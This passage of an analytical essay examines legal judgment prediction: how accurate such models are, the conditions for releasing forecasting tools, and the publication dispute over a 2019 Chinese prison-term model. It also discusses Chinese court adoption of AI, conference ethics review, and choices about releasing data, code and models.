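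Human judges make mistakes too, and it seems unfair to demand near-perfection from software alone. But a score for predicting rulings cannot show whether a model makes fewer mistakes than judges do. Suppose that judges decide 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly and that a model's output matches their rulings in 80%. Let *x* be the percentage of all cases in which the judge is wrong and the model disagrees with the judge. The model is then right in

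70 + 2*x* per cent of cases

where *x* can be anything from 0 to 10. The model could be right in as few as 70% of cases or as many as 90%, and its measured accuracy would be 80% either way. Even at best it would only equal the judges. A model that matched 95% of rulings could do better than they do, but researchers would need an independent way of identifying the wrong rulings to know whether it did.

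A stronger objection is that withholding a useful tool harms people. Someone who accepts a poor settlement because they had no forecast is harmed as much as someone who accepts it because of a bad forecast, and neither appears in any statistics. Valvoda and other colleagues make a similar point in a later paper on automating lawyers and judges. The two papers are compatible because the earlier one objects to automating judges, while the later one is more open to automating lawyers' work.

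This objection holds only if the tool works. A model that rarely identifies losing claims cannot help people avoid hopeless lawsuits, which is one of the main benefits they would lose if researchers withheld it. Withholding a system that had passed a realistic test would be much harder to defend, because researchers would have to justify leaving people without lawyers to guess their chances of winning.

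The third objection is that general-purpose chatbots already offer forecasts to anyone who asks. Yang and colleagues' results support this. They gave the facts of their test cases to Qwen-Max, Alibaba's general-purpose model, without search tools. It predicted the right charge in 76% of one set of cases and 83% of the other, compared with 79% and 84% for the specialised system, LegalEvolver. Keeping LegalEvolver off the market would therefore make little difference to anyone who wants to know the likely charge, although Qwen-Max got the exact prison term right only about 10% of the time, less than half as often as LegalEvolver.

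Chatbots weaken the case for withholding prototypes from the public, but they do not justify using predictions in court. An official tool would have an authority that a private chatbot account lacks, and it would affect every case the court handles. A master's thesis by Fernandes proposes using language models to sort petitions to the ECtHR at an early stage. The best set-up, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, was 73% accurate and correctly identified 81% of violations. If the Court prioritised petitions that such a system labelled "violation", almost one in five well-founded complaints would go into the slower queue.

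### Conditions for lifting the restriction

Medvedeva and McBride end their paper with a checklist for developers. It covers the intended user, the purpose and stage of use, the test data, the need for explanations, and the possible harms to individuals and to the legal system. They wrote it as a guide to building these systems, but it can also be used to judge whether a system is ready for release.

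Take an applicant to Strasbourg whose complaint the Court has just sent to the government. Medvedeva and McBride suggest that this person could use the Court's published summary to estimate the chance of success and decide whether to settle. A developer could reasonably offer such a forecast under the following conditions:

- A named user. The tool is for applicants who have reached this stage. Someone still deciding whether to apply has no summary from the Court and would need a different tool with its own tests.
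- Data available at that stage. Every text used in testing must predate the ruling. The summary gives mainly the applicant's side, so the tool must tell users that it has not taken the government's reply into account.
- A trial on pending cases. The developer deposits the forecasts with an outside body before the Court rules. After 100 rulings, a measured accuracy of 75% would still have a margin of error of about eight points either way, and after 1,000 rulings just under three. The results should show how often each kind of forecast was right and how well a simple guess would have done.
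- Legal explanations. Lawyers who do not know the outcome check a sample of the explanations for errors of law and for whether the reasons support the forecast. A tool sold only to law firms could do without this.
- Reported harms. The developer asks users whether they settled or withdrew because of the forecast, and publishes the errors for different groups. A withdrawn complaint never receives a ruling, so independent lawyers would have to review some of these cases to find out whether the applicants gave up good claims.

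JURI SAYS met part of this standard in 2020. It had an identifiable source of early documents, and its creators compared every prediction with the ruling. Publishing the forecasts in advance would have made the test more convincing, but it would also have let people act on them before anyone knew how reliable they were. Depositing forecasts under seal avoids that problem.

Medvedeva and McBride would not let judges use a system's predictions to make decisions or to check their planned rulings, even if the system met every condition. Anyone who disagrees would have to show that judges rule better with the predictions than without them, and testing how accurately the system forecasts decisions cannot show that.

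## When should research on predicting judgments be published, restricted or withheld?

Researchers who decide not to deploy a prototype still have to decide what to publish, because other people can deploy any model they can download. The best-known dispute over publication concerns a 2019 paper on predicting prison terms in China. In 2020 three researchers at the University of Melbourne asked whether a conference should have accepted it. A year later a legal scholar and a computer scientist in Britain defended its publication. Both sides made arguments that apply to most research in the field, but they also made the same mistake about where the data came from.

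### Predicting a term for each charge

Chinese defendants often face several charges at once, but earlier models predicted only the total sentence. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that predicts a separate term for each charge. In one of its cases, a man named Cui clashed with someone in a bar and later bit a police officer's arm. The court sentenced him to 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 months for obstructing public affairs.

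The model receives the prosecution's accusation and the list of charges. It represents each word by a list of numbers, *h*, and each charge by another, *c*. For every word it then computes a gate,

*g* = sigmoid(*W*[*h*; *c*] + *b*)

where [*h*; *c*] joins the two lists, and *W* and *b* contain values that the model learns in training. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Multiplying *h* by *g* weakens the parts of the word's representation that matter little for that charge. For obstructing public affairs, for example, the bite should count for more than the drinking. The model worked best with three layers of gates.

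To predict the total sentence, the researchers averaged the longest single term and the sum of all the terms, up to a maximum of 240 months. If the model predicted 12 months for each of Cui's two charges, the total would be (12 + 24)/2 = 18 months.

The data came from 238,749 published judgments covering 157 charges, and the researchers put the dataset online. The model predicted the exact prison term for a charge 8.9% of the time and came within 20% of it 42.6% of the time. These predictions were not quite forecasts because, although the accusation exists before the ruling, the researchers took the list of charges from the result of the judgment, so the input showed which charges had led to prison.

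In a section on ethics, Chen and colleagues warned that the model could learn past discrimination or fail on new kinds of crime, and that judges might depend on it too much. They recommended using it as "one anonymous checker" in the "Review Phase", when other judges check a presiding judge's decision.

The researchers' own results make this proposal look premature. The predicted total came within 20% of the real sentence in only 40.4% of cases, so alerting reviewers to every larger gap would produce about 596 alerts per 1,000 sentences. Some would be trivial, since 20% of a three-month sentence is only 18 days. Others would be misleading, because the accusation sometimes left out important facts, as the researchers found when they examined 100 predictions. One such fact was a recent earlier offence that calls for a heavier punishment. A judge who correctly took that offence into account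 could therefore trigger an alert.

### The 2020 audit

In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) examined the paper using questions from two guides to documenting datasets. They found "a level of ethical naivety and insensitivity", though they stressed that they did not want to shame the researchers and that others had published similar data.

The first concern Leins and colleagues raised was privacy. The dataset leaves out defendants' first names but keeps surnames, places and other names. They thought these details could identify people, especially members of ethnic minorities and residents of thinly populated areas. The risk is probably greater than they suggested, because someone could search the Chinese courts' database for a distinctive phrase from the dataset and find the original judgment, which usually gives an adult defendant's full name.

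The paper also mentions no ethics review. This omission is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because research ethics rules often exempt work on public records. American rules, for example, exempt much research that reuses publicly available information. But exempt data can still cause harm, and an outside reviewer could have asked why the researchers needed surnames to predict a prison term.

The paper also doesn't mention telling the defendants or court officials about the project. Asking well over 200,000 defendants for consent would have been impractical, and it could have spoiled the data for some purposes. For example, a study of bias based only on those who agreed would miss the people courts had treated worst if they were the hardest to reach. A public notice and a way to request removal would have been more realistic.

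Leins and colleagues also objected that the dataset could preserve convictions that courts later overturned, and that the researchers mentioned demographic bias without measuring it. They considered the 2016 ECtHR study more clearly aligned with "social good" because it predicted human rights violations. That comparison concerns only the purpose of the research. The ECtHR data raise greater privacy concerns because they usually include applicants' real names.

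### Dual use and primary use

Dual use is the possibility that something built for one purpose will serve another, harmful one. Leins and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI developed in 2019. The company feared that people would use it to write propaganda, so it at first released only a small version. It released larger versions over nine months while it studied misuse with other organisations, and found little evidence of misuse.

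They considered the prison-term model a different kind of problem because it could cause harm even when used as intended, to influence sentences. They asked how much weight judges should give its output, and suggested that courts should perhaps not use algorithms at all for decisions about a person's freedom.

If they are right, cleaner data and higher accuracy would not make the model acceptable. But this is an objection to courts using the model, and it counts against publication only if publication makes such use more likely. Publication can also help prevent such use by giving critics evidence against the model. The researchers reported that the model rarely predicts the exact term, whereas a company that sold the same system privately might never disclose its error rate.

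Leins and colleagues also cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning about responsibility for software. Many people build a program, errors are inevitable, users tend to blame the computer, and developers resist liability. In this case, a judge could blame the prediction for an unjust sentence, while the developer could reply that the judge made the decision.

### The comparison with bird-flu research

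The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make the H5N1 bird-flu virus spread between ferrets, which suggested it might also spread between people. When he submitted the work to an American journal, the Dutch government required him to apply for an export licence, which it later granted. An American advisory board first recommended leaving out key details, then changed its mind.

Leins and colleagues used the case to show that other sciences had already faced the question of who decides what to publish. They acknowledged that algorithms are unlikely to kill or to spread like a virus. Two other differences limit the comparison.

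A sentencing model affects defendants only if an institution uses it, and a legislature or senior court can forbid that use even after the paper is public. A dangerous virus, by contrast, can infect people without anyone's permission. Withholding the paper is therefore less important than it might be in virology, at least where courts obey such a ban.

Second, the Dutch government had a strong reason to prevent an outbreak, whereas the state could be the main customer for a sentencing model. Requiring a licence from the Chinese government would have given defendants little protection if the courts wanted to use the tool.

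### The case for academic freedom

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras replied in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* (2021) that the audit had left out academic freedom. They define this as scholars' freedom to choose their topics and standards without undue outside pressure, whether or not they work at a university. Aletras had co-written two of the ECtHR studies, so he was also defending a field in which he worked.

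They offer two reasons to value this freedom. The first is that people are more likely to discover the truth if researchers can pursue different approaches, including controversial ones. The second is that seeking knowledge is good in itself, and interfering with it violates the researcher's integrity. They argue that, for either reason, ethical assessment should start from a presumption in favour of research. Critics can overcome this presumption by showing a real probability of harm, not just a theoretical possibility. If the evidence is unclear, the research should go ahead.

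This presumption is a useful check on vague objections, since almost any legal dataset could conceivably harm someone. But the burden of proof should not fall entirely on critics, because developers often know much more about who might use a system. For example, a company knows which courts have asked for its product, which an outsider may be unable to learn from the published paper. It would be fairer to require researchers to disclose their funders, customers and planned uses, and then ask critics to explain why these make harm likely.

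Tsarapatsanis and Aletras also warn against moralism, which they define roughly as judging research by moral standards more demanding than the law and a few basic norms, such as not harming others. They compare blocking research because of its possible bad effects to suppressing art because it offends people. The comparison does not fit the audit well, because Leins and colleagues objected that the research could expose defendants or lead to unfair sentences, not that it offended them. Both objections rest on the norm against harming others, which Tsarapatsanis and Aletras explicitly accept as a basis for judging research.

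The warning applies more strongly to the suggestion that some research serves the "social good" and other research does not. Reviewers may disagree about which purposes are good, and a court's supporters might consider a study harmful because it embarrasses the court.

### Was use by Chinese courts only theoretical?

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras thought the chance that Chinese courts would use such an algorithm was "almost completely theoretical". They thought its use would require radical reform of the judicial system, but added that they were not experts on China and might be wrong.

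Chinese courts had been trying such tools for years when the prison-term paper appeared in November 2019. A district court in Zibo introduced sentencing software in 2006, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025). Yuan's *AI-assisted sentencing speeds up cases in judicial system* (2019) reported that the high court of Hainan province had introduced an AI system to standardise sentences and was encouraging lower courts to use it. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019) described fierce competition between companies and local courts to develop systems that would help judges decide similar cases alike.

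Some courts have adopted something very close to the proposed "Review Phase". According to the Blavatnik School of Government, a platform at the Jiangsu High People's Court compares the predicted sentence with the actual one and issues a warning if they differ by more than a fixed threshold.

The researchers also had closer ties to the courts than the phrase "designed by academics" suggests. Most of them worked for Gridsum, a Beijing company that sold software to courts. Gridsum's chief executive, Qi Guosheng, said in Caixin's *Winning Verdict for the AI Lawyer* (2017) that young judges' penalties could be "a bit off" from the national average and that the company's system let them consult experienced judges' verdicts. Gridsum's annual report for 2018 describes legal research tools for judges and "automatic verdict generation for the civil courts". One of the researchers behind the CAIL2018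 dataset worked at the Supreme People's Court (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, *CAIL2018*, 2018).

None of this shows that a court used the prison-term model, but judicial use was a realistic prospect in 2019, and evidence of that was available in English. Still, prediction is not the main use of AI in Chinese courts. Caixin's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) lists reviewing files, transcribing hearings, finding cases and drafting documents. It also reports that China's top judge warned against relying too much on AI, because only judges bear responsibility for rulings.

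Whether this counts against publication depends on how much the publication changed. The expected harm that it adds is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

where *p*₁ is the chance that a court adopts a harmful system if the researchers publish, *p*₀ is the chance if they don't, and *H* is the harm that adoption would cause. Suppose that adoption would add 10,000 months to defendants' sentences in total. In a country where courts are already building such systems, publication might raise the chance from 50% to 51%, adding an expected 100 months. In a country where courts have no such programme but might download a free model, it might raise the chance from 1% to 6%, adding 500 months. All these numbers are invented, but they show that publication can do more harm where courts are less likely to adopt a system.

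The evidence from China weakens the claim that harm was only theoretical, but it does not prove that the paper should have stayed unpublished, because Chinese courts had their own data and several suppliers. A free model that looked ready to use might have more effect on a court elsewhere with a small budget and no experts of its own.

### Which courts decided the cases?

Chen and colleagues describe their data as published records "from the Supreme People's Court of China". Both sides in the dispute took this to mean that the Supreme People's Court had decided the cases. Leins and colleagues wrote that its decisions could not be appealed. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argued that supreme courts give final judgments, so there was practically no chance that the cases would reopen and the dataset would influence a judge.

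The data came from China Judgments Online, the Supreme People's Court's national website. From January 2014 courts at every level had to publish their judgments online, and by August 2020 the site held more than 100 million documents, according to China Daily's *Number of judgments on China Judgments Online exceeds 100m* (2020). The IPKat's *China judicial adjudicative documents website with more than 100 million records* (2020) confirms that the site covers all four levels, from basic courts to the Supreme People's Court.

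The number of cases also rules out the Supreme People's Court as the main source. The court concluded 17,855 cases of all kinds in 2023, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog that follows it. At that rate it would need more than 13 years to decide 238,749 cases, even if it heard only criminal cases, and the website was only six years old when the paper appeared. Nearly all the judgments must therefore come from lower courts, as one would expect of cases like Cui's bar fight.

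This mistake affects both sides' arguments. Defendants can appeal against most first judgments, so the concern about overturned convictions is stronger than it appears in the audit. The argument from finality fails, although a judge is still unlikely to look up a defendant in a research dataset. A curious employer or neighbour is a more plausible danger. The likely users of a sentencing tool would also be trial judges with heavy workloads, who have less time than a supreme court to question a prediction.

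### Do public records and local norms settle the privacy question?

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras argue that the dataset added little risk because the judgments were already public. They also ask why researchers in Singapore, the United States or Africa should have to meet European privacy standards. They add that open justice may matter most where courts are less independent.

Standards differ between countries, even when people use the same words for them. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares courts in the United States, Britain and Australia with those in China, and finds that "transparency", "bias" and "fairness" have very different meanings. If an international conference asks only whether a model is "fair", researchers from different countries may therefore interpret the question differently.

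Privacy in court records is also a concern outside Europe. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows the reuse of lawfully published personal information within reasonable limits, but requires consent from the person it describes if the reuse has a major effect on their rights. A researcher who follows local norms in China now has to consider that effect too.

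Public access to court records can also shrink. The South China Morning Post's *China's top court launches new database of verdicts* reports that the Supreme People's Court admitted that courts were uploading fewer verdicts, citing security and privacy. Older copies therefore become more useful to scholars who want to scrutinise the courts, but they also mean that withdrawing a judgment does less to protect the defendant.

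### What conferences changed

Chen and colleagues presented their work at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The conference's 2019 call for papers had no rules on harm to the people described in the data. As Leins and colleagues explain, its research integrity provisions covered only matters such as anonymous submission, originality and truthful results. Reviewers who objected to the paper on ethical grounds had no procedure to follow.

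By the following year, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, had adopted the code of ethics of a larger computing association. The organisers of the EMNLP 2020 conference asked authors to discuss any ethical issues in their papers and reserved the right to reject work "on ethical grounds".

Most major ACL conferences now share a review system, ACL Rolling Review, which requires authors to complete a checklist on responsible research. They must state what risks their work poses, whether their data identify individuals and what they did to protect those people. Where relevant, they must also say whether they obtained consent and whether an ethics board approved the data collection. The checklist draws partly on an earlier one that Leins and Baldwin helped to write. Papers must include a section on limitations, and authors can add an ethics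 statement that doesn't count towards the page limit. If a reviewer flags a serious concern, specialist ethics reviewers can examine the paper and recommend changes or rejection.

This procedure would probably have improved the prison-term paper. The researchers would have had to explain why they kept surnames, and a reviewer could have asked them to remove the names before publication. But completing a checklist does not settle whether courts should use sentencing predictions at all. Authors can also answer every question without saying much, as the vague conditions for deploying LegalEvolver show.

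Conference review has two other weaknesses. It covers only submitted work, so a company can avoid it by selling a product without publishing a paper. It also often happens after researchers have posted their data and code online, and rejecting the paper does not remove the copies others have downloaded.

Leins and colleagues proposed requiring a structured risk assessment for every release of code or a model, with a plan for managing any risks, but they doubted that the ACL had the resources to screen papers on ethical grounds. Reviewers of a paper like this one would also need to know the relevant legal system. An expert on Chinese courts could have corrected the mistake about the Supreme People's Court in a few minutes.

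### Choosing what to release

A project on predicting judgments usually produces a paper, a dataset, computer code and a trained model. Researchers can decide separately whether to publish, restrict or withhold each one.

| | Main risk of open release | Most useful restriction | Cost of that restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Others can copy the method | Leave out details that identify people in the cases | Usually small |
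| Data | People can find defendants or victims, and nobody can recall the copies | Gated access, limited to approved users | Fewer people can check the results |
| Code | Others can build the same system from their own data | Usually none, unless the code itself collects or links personal data | The results are harder to reproduce |
| Trained model | A court or company can use it at once, and it may contain text from the cases | Gated access through a server that the researchers control | The researchers must maintain the server, and outsiders can run fewer tests |

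The effect of restricting access depends on who grants it. China Justice Observer describes a national database of judgments that only court staff can search. This protects the privacy of people in the judgments, but it also keeps outsiders from using the database to investigate the courts. An independent committee would be better suited to control access than the institution being studied. For South Korea, Choi and Oh propose establishing governed access to court data before any AI system is deployed.

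Staged release means giving a model first to a few people and then to more. It works best when misuse is visible, as it might be if someone used GPT-2 to fill websites with propaganda. A court that runs a sentencing model on its own network leaves no public trace, so researchers would learn little from even nine months without reported misuse. They should therefore define in advance a test for the end of each stage and be willing to stop the release if the model fails.

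A team can also publish only aggregate results, such as average sentences for different groups. These are usually much safer to publish than individual cases, but small groups can still expose people. Suppose one table gives an average sentence of 14 months for 20 defendants in a town, and another gives 13 months for the 19 men among them. The only woman's sentence must be 20 × 14 − 19 × 13 = 33 months. Researchers can prevent this by combining small groups and checking what readers could calculate from several tables together.

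Releasing nothing protects people most, but it hides failures. Another team may spend years on the same idea, or a court may buy a similar product without learning that an earlier one failed. Even when a model is too risky to share, the researchers can usually publish a paper that explains why.

### An audit, a sentencing model and a judge predictor

These choices would lead to different releases for three kinds of project.

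| | Audit of court bias | Sentencing model | Tool that predicts named judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Open | Open, with error rates and simple baselines | Open, without individual judges' scores |
| Data | Gated; aggregate results open | Gated | Gated, with codes in place of names |
| Code | Open | Open | Open, except for any part that links rulings to names |
| Model | Gated, for other auditors | Gated at first, then staged | No release |

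The case for publication is strongest for audits, because they help the public hold courts to account. Other researchers need the code to check whether an apparent bias comes from a programming error, and some need the cases too. The public needs the aggregate results, but not the defendants' names.

Even an audit can be misused. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a Chinese study of sentencing deviations, trained four models on 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018 and compared the predicted sentences with the real ones to detect abnormal cases. An independent researcher could use a list of such cases to look for groups that courts treat too harshly, but a court president could use it to pressure judges who depart from the average. Auditors can reduce this danger by publishing patterns for each charge or region and restricting access to the list of individual judgments.

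For a sentencing model like the one in the 2019 paper, the dataset needs more protection than the method. Hiding the code would achieve little, because a court that wants such a model can train one on its own files. Restricting access to the data would protect defendants, and the researchers could delete surnames without making the predictions noticeably worse. Restricting access to the trained model would mainly stop courts and companies from adopting it casually.

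Independent researchers could first test that model on recent cases and compare its errors for different groups. If it passed, judges could try it on written test cases, and only a clear improvement in their decisions would justify a wider release. The 2019 model would probably fail the first test, because its predictions often missed the actual sentence by more than 20%.

The case for withholding a model is clearest when it predicts how named judges will rule. *The Judge Variable* challenges the usual practice of predicting rulings without considering who the judge is, and researchers have good reason to study whether the judge's identity matters. They can replace names with codes and check whether a model's predictions improve when it receives the code, which doesn't require a working predictor of a particular judge's next ruling.

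The choice also depends on the country's law. France's ban on judge profiling would probably cover the tool and might cover the coded study. In the United States, where companies already sell such profiles, a university could instead publish each judge's past record for free, with margins of error and a description of the cases the judge hears.
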